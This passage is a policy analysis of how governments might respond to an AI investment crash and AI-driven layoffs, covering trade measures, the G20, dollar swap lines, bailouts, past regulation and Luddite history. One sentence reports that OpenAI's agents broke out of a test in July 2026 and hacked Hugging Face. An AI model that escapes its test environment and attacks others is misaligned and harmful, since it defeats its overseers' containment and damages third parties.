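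Governments can change visa fees quickly. In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and it took effect two days later. Spread over a three-year visa, the fee is about $33,000 a year, or 28% of the salary of a programmer who earns $120,000. It does not help workers whom software has already replaced. Some employers will hire Americans instead of paying it, but others will send the work to countries such as India or give it to an AI.

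### Measures against foreign AI services

When a country buys its AI from abroad, the profits and most of the taxes on them go to another country. Several governments already have a digital services tax, which takes a small percentage of large technology companies' revenue from local users. Britain charges 2% on the revenue of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. An AI subscription does not obviously fit any of these categories, so the government might have to widen the tax to cover it.

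Such a tax would recover very little of the lost revenue. In the earlier example of a German insurer that replaced a clerk with an AI service costing €15,000 a year, the state lost €13,500 a year even after taxing the insurer's extra profit. A 3% tax on the service would bring in €450. The rate would have to be 90% to make up the whole loss. The United States also treats these taxes as discrimination against its companies. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

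Data localisation rules require companies to keep certain data in the country. India, for example, has applied such a rule to payment data since 2018. If a bank has to process its customers' records at home, a foreign AI company that serves it must build or rent a data centre there, which creates construction work and some tax revenue but does not save the jobs of the bank's clerks. After an investment crash the rule could be costly, because local companies could not use the cheap spare capacity in data centres abroad.

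A regulator can also block a service. In 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. Unlike a tariff, such a ban would stop some automation within days. But it would also take the tool away from everyone who uses it to work better, and companies could switch to a model they run on their own computers.

### Subsidies and export controls

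Subsidies for domestic AI would be a natural response to a crash. Governments can sometimes pay them quickly, as in August 2025, when the American government turned grants it had promised the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. A subsidy could save a company that has good technology but has run out of cash. But if AI companies had failed because there were too many data centres, subsidies would keep the surplus centres running and lower the price that unsubsidised rivals abroad could charge. The United States accuses 14 trading partners of doing much the same in manufacturing. After a displacement shock, a subsidy for AI would add to the job losses unless it paid for new kinds of work.

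Export controls stop rivals from buying a technology but leave domestic companies free to use it. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which had normally refused sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, began to consider them case by case. The government also arranged to collect 25% of the chips' value as they passed through the United States from Taiwan to China. These controls hurt Chinese AI developers and reduce American chip makers' sales. They would not prevent a crash, and the loss of Chinese orders would hurt the chip makers more after one.

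On 16 October 2026 China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export control list. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export if they followed the rules. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives two examples of technologies whose export would be banned: the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, core government business or critical networks.

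The draft controls cover Chinese companies that install restricted models abroad but not foreigners who use a model over the internet, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. A Brazilian bank could keep sending documents to a model in Hangzhou, but a Chinese developer might need permission to install the same model on the bank's own servers. Technology that is already public through open-source releases is exempt. The controls would therefore do little to slow automation in Brazil, and they do not apply to automation in China.

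China's commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). That description is hard to reconcile with the timing, during a contest with the United States over AI. The draft may still change, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that lasts until the final list takes effect.

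The memory chip shortage tests whether governments hoard scarce goods, as many did with masks in 2020. By early December 2026 no government appeared to have kept ordinary memory chips at home because of the shortage. Since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that AI processors need, but it did so to slow Chinese AI rather than to supply Americans. This does not rule out the hoarding hypothesis. Germany banned mask exports because its own hospitals needed masks, whereas South Korea makes far more memory than it uses and profits from the high prices. The United States, which makes some memory and wants much more, would be more likely to restrict exports. A crash would end the shortage and, with it, the motive to hoard.

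### A narrower G20

The G20's leaders will meet at Trump's golf resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The United States, which holds the presidency this year, has not invited the heads of the IMF or the World Bank, according to Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva has attended every leaders' summit since she became head of the IMF in 2019. The United Nations was not invited either, according to *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026).

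American officials say the G20 had become unwieldy. According to Al-Eqtisadiah's *واشنطن تستبعد رئيسي صندوق النقد والبنك الدولي من قمة العشرين* (2026), a White House official said in 2025 that the list of participants had grown too long and that the administration would shorten it. Even after the cuts, 34 countries are expected at the Miami summit. The administration also wants the group to concentrate on growth, affordable energy, lighter regulation and new technology. A shorter agenda has some merit, since it leaves more time for difficult bargaining. The first leaders' summit, in 2008, dealt with one crisis, and governments broke many of the promises in the long declarations that followed.

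Critics say the agenda has changed more than it has shrunk. Two delegates told the South China Morning Post that American negotiators had pressed to remove language on poverty, the energy transition and gender, and to focus on immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One complained that the wording favoured the United States over smaller, developing economies (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). Both spoke anonymously during the negotiations, so this is one side's account. But a narrow agenda that includes immigration and omits poor countries' problems would be poorly suited to a crisis in which those countries ran out of dollars.

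The effect of the IMF's absence is less clear. Its board can approve loans without a summit, and the fund says it remains in close contact with the American authorities. But in 2009 the leaders chose to channel most of their money through the IMF, and a similar arrangement would be awkward to make without its head at the summit. Bessent also stayed away from the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok in October, citing engagements at home.

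The meetings before Miami went badly. The foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October and issued no communiqué, because they disagreed about trade, wars and Russia's presence. At the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, China objected to parts of the chair's statement about economic imbalances. The German finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, criticised the uncertainty that American tariffs had created. Many ministers shared Washington's worries about Chinese exports but did not want to respond with tariffs.

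The group could recover under Britain, which takes over in 2027 and has privately said that it plans to invite both institutions to its summit in Manchester that November. Debt and international finance are likely to be priorities there. The outcome of a crash may depend on whether it comes before or after Britain takes over. For trade, a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Miami could matter more than the joint declaration, because the truce between their countries expires on 10 January. Under the November proposal, the new duty on China could double to 40% if the United States decided that China had broken the truce.

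### AI governance outside the G20

Washington has also asked the G20 not to create new bodies to govern AI. According to Stan, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the September meeting where it made the request, and Canada signalled that it wanted more emphasis on public trust and safety. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States can block a new body, though it cannot impose its view on the other members.

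On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

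The Paris Call's alerts could help if someone used AI to attack a payment system and the affected countries had signed the call. Neither initiative deals with tariffs, lost wages or a shortage of dollars, so they would offer almost nothing to a government facing mass layoffs.

### Trade rules without a court of appeal

Countries can still bring trade disputes to the WTO, and a panel can still rule on them. But the losing country can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. The European Union, China, Japan, Britain and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The United States and India have not joined them.

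Even a working WTO court would be slow to respond to an AI crash. Panels usually take more than a year, so the crash could be over before the first ruling, and the winning country gets no compensation for the sales it lost in the meantime. In 2026 American judges did more than the WTO to restrain American tariffs, but they could do so only because Congress had written limits into the laws.

The United States now relies on separate deals with its partners. An American official said that none of the proposed duties would exceed the caps in those deals. The cap in Japan's deal gives Japanese exporters some certainty, but no independent court enforces it. If the Japanese government thought the United States had broken the deal, it could complain, retaliate or accept the new rate.

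Rules on digital trade have weakened too. Since 1998 WTO members have repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. In 2024 they extended the promise to 31 March 2026 at the latest, and some developing countries wanted to end it because they were losing revenue. Without it, a country could try to charge duty on AI services delivered online under WTO rules, unless it has promised otherwise in another agreement. Indonesia created tariff categories for digital goods in 2018 and set the rate at zero, then agreed in a 2025 deal with the United States to remove them. Such a duty would also be hard to collect. A customs authority can see that a company in Jakarta pays an American supplier every month, but to apply a border adjustment for an automation tax, it would need to know how much human work the payment replaced.

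### Dollars in an emergency

The Federal Reserve has permanent swap lines with the central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan, the euro area and Switzerland. The nine temporary lines it opened in 2020 expired in December 2021. South Korea, which would be among the first to suffer if chip orders collapsed, had one of those lines and would need a new one.

Central banks without a Federal Reserve swap line can borrow dollars through a lending facility that the Federal Reserve opened in 2020 and made permanent in 2021. Each approved central bank can borrow up to $60 billion for short periods, with US government bonds as collateral. India, which has never had a swap line, holds plenty of these bonds. The facility would not help a country that has already sold its reserves to defend its currency.

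Some foreign officials doubt that the swap lines are safe from politics. Reuters reported in March 2025 that European central bankers and supervisors had discussed whether they could still rely on the lines under Trump. The president cannot order the Federal Reserve to close a line, but he nominates its seven governors, who hold a majority on the twelve-member committee that authorises the lines. The lines' best protection is probably the Federal Reserve's interest in keeping dollar shortages abroad from disrupting American markets.

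The Treasury can also lend dollars, and its decisions are openly political. In October 2025 it gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line shortly before an election there. Argentina's president was an ally of Trump, and a government on worse terms with Washington could not expect the same help.

Alternatives to the dollar swap lines are untested or unsuitable. Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea have a $240 billion arrangement for lending to one another, but none of them used it in its first 15 years. A member can draw only 40% of its share without an IMF programme. China's central bank has swap lines with dozens of countries, but they supply yuan, so a Malaysian bank that owed dollars would still have to find someone willing to exchange its yuan for dollars.

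### Repeating 2008 without the G20

The parts of the 2008–09 response that worked fastest did not depend on the G20, so a weak G20 harms such measures less than one might expect.

| Part of the response | Who has to agree | Prospects at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar loans to central banks | The Federal Reserve | Good for five, uncertain for the rest |
| Joint interest rate cuts | Each central bank | Possible, if inflation is falling |
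| Stimulus | Each government and its legislature | Possible, but many have large debts |
| IMF loans from existing funds | A majority of votes on the IMF's board | Good |
| A new issue of special drawing rights | 85% of IMF votes | Depends on the United States |
| More money for the IMF | The lending governments and their legislatures | Poor |
| A standstill pledge on trade | All G20 members | Poor |

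The United States holds about 16.5% of IMF votes. It cannot block an ordinary loan alone, but it can block a new issue of special drawing rights. The IMF can already lend roughly $1 trillion, more than the $750 billion target set at the 2009 London summit. It would urgently need new money only if several large countries needed help at once.

A standstill pledge is the least likely item, since the summit's host proposed tariffs on most of the other large economies less than three weeks beforehand. Its absence may do only modest harm, because the 2008 pledge did little to restrain the governments that signed it, and floating currencies, which probably did more, are still in place. But the largest economy now raises tariffs even while it is growing. In 2008 it was unclear whether a slump would turn governments towards protection, whereas if a crash came in 2027, some would already be protectionist.

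Smaller groups could handle some of the rest. The central banks with permanent swap lines could agree on joint lending by telephone. The European Union could stop its members from restricting exports to one another, as it did in March 2020. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could promise not to undercut one another in chips, although each would have reason to suspect the others of secretly helping their companies.

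A displacement shock would call for agreements that governments did not need in 2008, above all on taxing the profits of AI companies. Governments have recently moved further from agreement on such taxes. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, with rules that let other governments collect the difference if a company's home country taxed it less. In January 2026, after American pressure, they exempted groups based in the United States from those rules. A country can still tax the profits that an American AI company records within its borders, but a company that sells its service from abroad may record very little profit there.

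## How a crash would change governments' support for AI

After an investment crash, governments could lose interest in AI, regulate it or pay to keep it going. Past crashes suggest that new rules would mostly cover debt and accounting rather than AI itself. When share prices fell in autumn 2026, American officials dismissed the danger of a wider collapse, while the White House looked for ways to help the industry without a bailout.

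### Retrenchment, regulation or rescue

In retrenchment, investors stop paying for data centres, politicians stop promoting them, and AI development slows without any agreement to slow it. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory triples its spending on computing every year, and each dollar buys 40% more computing than the year before. The computing it buys grows 4.2-fold a year (3 × 1.4). If a crash halves its budget, it buys only 0.7 times as much as in the previous year, a sixth of what it had planned. If bankrupt rivals' chips also go on sale at half price, it buys 1.4 times as much, a third of what it had planned. Researchers could still find more efficient methods, so progress would probably slow by less than spending.

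AI has lost government support before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field's results in a report for Britain's research council, which then stopped funding AI at most universities. Government funding resumed in 1983, after Japan had launched an ambitious project to build intelligent computers and both Britain and the United States feared falling behind. Lighthill argued that AI did not work, but Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, attributes the falls of November 2026 to how companies had financed AI, and thinks the technology can thrive while many of its investors lose money. If he is right, governments would have much less reason to abandon AI than Britain had in 1973.

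Regulation requires voters who blame the industry and a legislature that can pass a law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so any limits on AI that he opposed would need many Republican votes.

In a rescue, the state keeps AI companies going as strategic assets, and the AI race continues on public money. A 2026 paper from Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests that governments might come to see these companies as too important to national power to fail, and might take over some of their infrastructure spending. They could not take over much of it. The paper puts the Pentagon's contracts with large technology companies at $53 billion between 2018 and 2022, or about $11 billion a year. *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) puts this year's investment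 in AI at nearly $1 trillion. Even ten times the Pentagon's annual spending on those contracts would replace only about a tenth of that investment, so a rescue might save a few leading developers but not the construction boom.

Governments can also rescue an industry and then regulate it. Congress approved $700 billion for troubled banks in October 2008 and passed strict new rules for them less than two years later.

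### What Congress regulated after 2000 and 2008

| | Dot-com crash | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Main American law | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 |
| Delay | 28 months after the Nasdaq's peak | 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed |
| Final votes | House 423–3, Senate 99–0 | House 237–192, Senate 60–39 |
| What it regulated | Company accounts and auditors | Banks, derivatives and mortgages |
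| What it left mostly alone | The internet | How credit-rating agencies earn their money |

Most of the internet companies that failed after 2000 had spent more than they earned, and Congress did little about that. It acted after frauds at two large companies, the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later. The act made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts and stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited.

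The internet kept its political support after the dot-com crash. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, asked Congress for a law on online privacy. By October 2001 its new chairman did not want one. The next month Congress extended a ban on taxing internet access. A new president and the attacks of 11 September may explain the commission's change of position better than the crash does, but the crash did not turn Congress against the technology.

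The laws passed after the 2008 crisis went much further. Dodd-Frank introduced annual stress tests for large banks, limited their trading for their own profit, and made mortgage lenders check that borrowers could repay. Regulators from the main financial centres also agreed on Basel III, which in effect raised the core capital a bank needed, meaning its shareholders' money, from 2% to 7% of its risk-weighted assets. Governments had good reason to act together, since a country that acted alone might have lost business to foreign banks with looser rules.

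New rules after a crash only loosely match who gets blamed. After the 2008 crisis, many people blamed the rating agencies for giving top marks to bad mortgage bonds, because the banks that sold the bonds also chose and paid the agencies. The Senate voted to have an independent board assign the agencies, but the final law mainly required a study, and banks still choose and pay them. That law and the 2002 law passed after the dot-com crash dealt mostly with how investors and banks had lost money. Bad lending had caused the losses in 2008, so the later law regulated the financial industry itself. The 2002 law regulated company accounts rather than internet businesses, because the fraud had been in the accounts.

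### Rules on finance or rules on AI

An AI crash would resemble 2002 more than 2008 in this respect. The losses would come from debt, circular deals and optimistic accounts, so the obvious remedies would be limits on borrowing and better disclosure. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, already wants regulators to reduce risk and debt at banks and pension funds before a crisis, and he complains about corporate structures that hide who would bear the losses. But he writes that AI has "boundless potential", and he doesn't ask for limits on what companies build.

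Financial rules might slow AI only a little. Suppose a bank has to fund each $100 it lends to a data centre with $8 of capital instead of $4. If shareholders expect a 12% return and depositors accept 4%, the extra $4 of capital costs the bank 32 cents a year more than deposits would, which would raise the interest rate on the loan by about a third of a percentage point. A cap on the total a bank may lend to the industry would have a much larger effect.

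A crash might lead to more regulation of AI than the dot-com crash did of the internet, because few people in 2002 thought the internet was dangerous, whereas AI already has a safety debate. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. If damages for such an attack bankrupted a developer and set off the crash, unsafe AI would have caused the losses, and rules on AI would be the natural response. A crash would also leave the industry with less money for lobbying, but it would give companies a new argument, that they are close to bankruptcy and cannot afford new rules.

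Sinha (2025), in *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, argues on financial grounds for regulating AI's uses. He cites Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who observed that deregulation came before the Depression, the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s and the crisis of 2008. Sinha thinks rules on AI would likewise restrain excessive valuations. Barr's examples are all crashes, so they can't show how often governments deregulate without one. They also involve financial rules, while Sinha is proposing rules on how AI is used. A rule that stopped hospitals from using unreliable AI might be worthwhile, but it would do little to stop data-centre companies from borrowing too much.

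### Who would gain, America or China?

Several writers expect a crash to help China. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that American companies short of money would raise their prices and look for military contracts. Chinese companies, which already offer cheaper open models, would then take over the mass market, especially in developing countries. Many of these customers would stay, because changing suppliers gets harder as a country builds more of its systems on one company's technology. The paper partly assumed that AI models had stopped improving quickly, which turned out to be wrong in 2026, but its argument does not depend on that assumption because a crash can happen while models improve.

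In a commentary for ORF Middle East, a branch of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, Pranoy Jainendran predicts wider damage, including a weaker dollar and weaker American alliances. He advises the United States to sustain the bubble until the economy catches up with it, as he thinks China did in the 2000s. He even proposes controlling the release of major breakthroughs so that existing data centres don't become obsolete before they have earned back their cost. Such a rescue would slow AI down to protect investors rather than to improve safety. It would probably fail, because Chinese developers would have no reason to hold back their own breakthroughs.

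State funding is the best evidence that China would suffer less from a crash. China invested an estimated $98 billion in AI in 2025, including $56 billion from the government, according to a 2026 Chatham House paper. If private investors halved their share and the state kept paying, the total would fall by only 21%, to $77 billion. But the largest American cloud companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year, according to the same paper. If they halved their spending, they would still invest almost twice China's reduced total. A crash could therefore narrow the American lead in spending without ending it.

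China is exposed in other ways. In an August 2026 opinion piece in The Week, Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral student in international studies, argues that the United States would suffer a larger financial shock than China, but its armed forces would go on using the AI already built into their systems. China's state banks would protect its companies from panicking investors, but those companies depend on scarce advanced chips. Mahajan thinks a crash could leave the chip industry in the hands of a few cautious firms and make that dependence worse.

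Chinese share prices were also vulnerable. *Asia rescues markets, Trump rescues Jensen Huang* (Pesek, 2026) reports that state-backed funds put record sums into the Shanghai market on 20 November 2026. China's exchanges also cut the minimum deposit for buying shares with borrowed money from 100% of the loan to 80%, reversing a January increase meant to discourage such borrowing. Relaxing that safeguard suggests the government did not think China was immune.

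Chips might also become easier for China to get. In War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025), Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, predicts that a crash would leave manufacturers with unsold chips that they would be eager to sell to China. He also fears that a president seeking a trade deal during a recession might offer to weaken American support for Taiwan. He urges Washington not to concede on either chips or Taiwan, because chips are China's main bottleneck and the lost advantage would outlast the recession. A glut seems more likely than Mahajan's shortage, at least at first, because it would appear within months, while the industry would take years to consolidate.

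Webster wants Congress to give American customers first claim on advanced chips and to require congressional approval before the government substantially loosens export controls. First claim would achieve little if a glut made chips easy to buy. The approval rule would matter more, though controls can loosen without a crash. Chatham House noted in December 2025, during the boom, that Trump had recently announced he would allow sales of the H200 chip to approved customers in China. In the same article, Chatham House expects a crash to create pressure on Washington to add controls to protect a shrinking lead. The result may depend on whether the president listens more to chip makers or to security officials.

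### Would the country that fell behind want to talk?

A government gains from freezing a race if it expects to be in a worse position later. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China, and both expect a crash to cut the lead to six months. The United States would want a freeze, but China would want to continue. If both expected the lead to grow, their wishes would be reversed. So a crash that hurts one country more makes that country more eager for a deal and its rival less willing to accept one. They could still agree if continuing would do each of them more harm than its place in the race was worth, for instance because both were short of money or both feared an accident.

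Two episodes from the last century fit this reasoning. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States, which thought it was behind and had plenty of money, founded a research agency and a space agency within a year. In 1922, by contrast, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The First World War had left several of them with heavy debts, and each could count the others' ships. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the countries soon began competing to build those instead. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a crash would lead to talks on limits only if it hurt both countries badly, and that the talks would need something easy to count, such as large data centres.

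Talks on accidents are easier because no one has to give up a lead. By September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led talks with China on AI safety and national security (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). In October he announced that the United States would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). But Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and if he believes that, he would probably respond to a crash by spending more.

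### Promises not to rescue anyone

The American debate on bailouts began in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Tangermann's *No Bailouts* describes the quick retreat that followed. Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, denied wanting government guarantees. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and said that other companies would replace any that failed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that officials confirmed the idea was not under consideration.

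Lenders may not believe such promises, and their doubts are worth money to the industry. Suppose a lender could earn a safe return of $f$. It thinks the borrower will default with probability $p$, and that it would then recover a fraction $R$ of the loan. It will ask for an interest rate of

$$i=\frac{1+f-pR}{1-p}-1$$

If a lender needs an expected return of 5%, sees a 10% chance of default and expects to recover 40% of the principal after one, it charges 12.2% interest. If it sees an even chance that the government would repay the loan after a default, its expected recovery rises to 70% and the rate drops to 8.9%. On a loan of $10 billion, the borrower saves about $330 million a year, although the government has promised nothing. The borrower will probably take on more debt as a result, which makes a default more damaging and a rescue harder to refuse.

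Senator Elizabeth Warren raised this danger that month in a letter to the White House, published with the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). She suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the state would have to step in. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, replied in effect that technology companies are not banks, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. He is right that customers could switch to another chatbot more easily than do without their bank deposits. But if banks and insurers had lent heavily to AI companies, the government could let the companies fail and still have to rescue their lenders.

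Legislators also find it hard to refuse a rescue once a panic has begun. The House of Representatives rejected the bank bailout on 29 September 2008, share prices plunged the same day, and the House approved a revised version later that week. Schiff wants Congress to rule out a bailout of AI companies in advance. The Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asks Democrats to refuse them public money "under any circumstance". Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that Democrats could build a lasting majority after a crash only if they refused to help the industry. Such promises would be more convincing if regulators also limited banks' exposure to the industry, because refusing a rescue would then do less damage.

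### Shares for the public

Trump has been more open to taking stakes in AI companies than to guaranteeing their debts. In June 2026 he said that the government might take such stakes and called the partnership "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). In an October interview, Trump repeated that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

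If a government bought new shares in an AI company during a crash, it would be bailing the company out. Accepting donated shares would not be a bailout, because the company would be giving value to the public. In either case, the government would have a financial reason not to limit AI. If it owned a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 20% would cost the government $20 billion on paper. Some politicians would accept that loss, but it would give opponents of the rule a stronger case.

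### Statements and measures during the autumn falls

On 21 October 2026 Bessent dismissed the possibility that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). On 2 November another White House adviser, Kevin Hassett, said there was no risk of a wholesale sell-off, because companies with plenty of cash could buy or fund any that got into trouble (东方财富网, 2026, *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火”*). Sanders, from the other end of politics, says the largest technology companies "must" pay for any rescue instead of taxpayers (Common Dreams, 2026, *‘Too Big to Fail’?*). These companies may have less to spend than Hassett and Sanders assume. The European Central Bank found that most of the American hyperscalers spent more cash in 2026 than their businesses brought in (cited in Croucher).

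On 22 November Trump wrote that shares had lost more than $6 trillion since the Democrats' election victory, and that this was "100%" the Democrats' fault, according to 金融界's *特朗普将美股蒸发6万亿美元归咎于民主党！贝森特却称抛售由多重因素推动* (2026). Bessent said that several factors had contributed. He also warned the Federal Reserve the same day that further tightening could hurt the economy, according to 中财网's *随着AI泡沫担忧加剧，美财长警示美联储过度紧缩或重创经济* (2026). Bessent's account fits the dates better, since share prices had begun to fall in October, before the election. But if many voters accept Trump's explanation, a crash could turn them against regulation instead of AI companies.

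The administration offered help that needed no public money. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call this a covert bailout, a term from the law professor Cheryl Block for looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition that props up struggling firms. They list three examples:

- In August the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, exempted some data centre bonds from rules on packaging loans for sale to investors.
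- On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- Later that month the Senate passed a bill that would make it easier to build data centres and supply them with power.

Their definition is broad enough to include almost any policy a company likes, and the August exemption came before the falls. The change on liability is stronger evidence. In September, still before the falls, Bessent refused to give AI laboratories a "liability shield" and said they could slow down whenever they wanted. The White House says it was updating old rules, but Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the new limits on liability would protect AI developers from paying for hacks like the one on Hugging Face. If so, the administration relaxed a rule on AI just as investors were pulling out, the opposite of what would be expected on the regulation path.

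Trump also pressured Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned that month during a personal scandal. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and Nvidia's shares rose 32% that day. Common Dreams reports that some people saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry, though the government spent nothing.

Asian governments intervened more directly. According to Pesek, South Korea set up a fund to support share prices, and Taiwan banned short selling (bets that a share will fall) and used a $15 billion state fund to buy shares. Like China's measures, these supported investors in general rather than AI companies in particular. They did little harm to neighbouring countries, so they were not beggar-thy-neighbour policies. But they do not appear to have been coordinated either, since each government acted for its own market and Pesek mentions no agreement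 between them.

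## How mass layoffs would change governments' willingness to limit AI

Mass layoffs would put governments under conflicting pressures. Workers who had lost their jobs would want AI slowed, but a country that slowed it alone might lose industry and military power to countries that did not. How much a country risked would depend largely on which limits voters asked for. A rule that stops insurers from replacing their clerks with AI would weaken a country against its rivals far less than a rule that stops its laboratories from building stronger models. Anger about jobs is therefore more likely to lead to rules for employers than to limits on AI development.

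### When rulers blocked machines

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that, for centuries, governments often sided with workers against new machines. FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, reviewed the book in *Automation a boon or bane for workers* (2020). Craft guilds, which controlled who could practise a trade, opposed inventions that threatened their members' work, and rulers usually banned the machines because they feared unrest. According to Frey and Rahbari's *Automation and its enemies*, many European cities outlawed automatic looms in the 17th century for this reason. As late as the early 19th century, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and the import of new technology.

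Frey gives two main reasons why Britain behaved differently. Merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines had gained influence in Parliament. Britain was also competing with other powers for trade and empire, which persuaded the rest of the elite that holding back machines would weaken the country. In 1769 Parliament made destroying machinery punishable by death. When textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines in 1811, the government sent 12,000 troops against them, a larger army than Wellington took to the Peninsular War against Napoleon in 1808 (Frey, Berger and Chen, *Political machinery*, 2018).

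The workers had good reason to object. Frey and his co-authors cite estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14%. Working hours rose by 20%, so real hourly pay fell by about 5% (1.14 ÷ 1.20 = 0.95), although the figure for hours covers slightly different years.

Frey (2019), in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, says the main difference between today's workers and the Luddites is that today's workers can vote. But the Austrian emperor blocked factories even though he faced no elections. China's government, which voters cannot remove, might also restrict AI if it feared unrest.

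### Objections to Frey

Historians disagree about how badly British workers did. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) says that many prominent economic historians reject the idea that average wages took fifty years to rise. Frey and his co-authors acknowledge the dispute. One early study found that real wages were rising soon after 1815, and another dated the improvement to the 1820s. They still side with the pessimists, partly because British men were shorter in 1850 than in 1760 and people ate less in 1850 than in 1800. Average wages can rise while hand-loom weavers are ruined, and the rioters were workers like the weavers.

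Another objection is that economic competition alone may have defeated earlier bans on technology. *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2018) argues that industrialisation depended on competition between the areas that different guilds controlled. In the French town of Lille, for example, the textile industry relaxed its guild's training rules in the late 17th century because rural weavers outside the guilds were taking its business, according to VoxEU's *Unleashing growth*. If competition between neighbouring towns was enough to defeat a ban, peace between the great powers would not make AI easy to limit, because a country whose companies had to do without it would still lose business through ordinary trade.

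According to the same article, resistance in the west of England to the scribbling machine, which prepared wool for spinning, ended in 1795 after trade boomed. People who can find other work have less reason to fight a machine. So resistance to AI would probably last longer if the layoffs came during a recession.

The FEPS review instead criticises Frey for treating technology as something that simply arrives. Early manufacturers designed machines that could be operated by children, who were cheaper and easier to control than skilled men. By the 1830s about half of the textile workforce were children. Parliament then began to restrict child labour, and Britain remained the world's leading industrial power for decades. A state under strong competitive pressure could therefore limit how employers used machines without giving up the machines.

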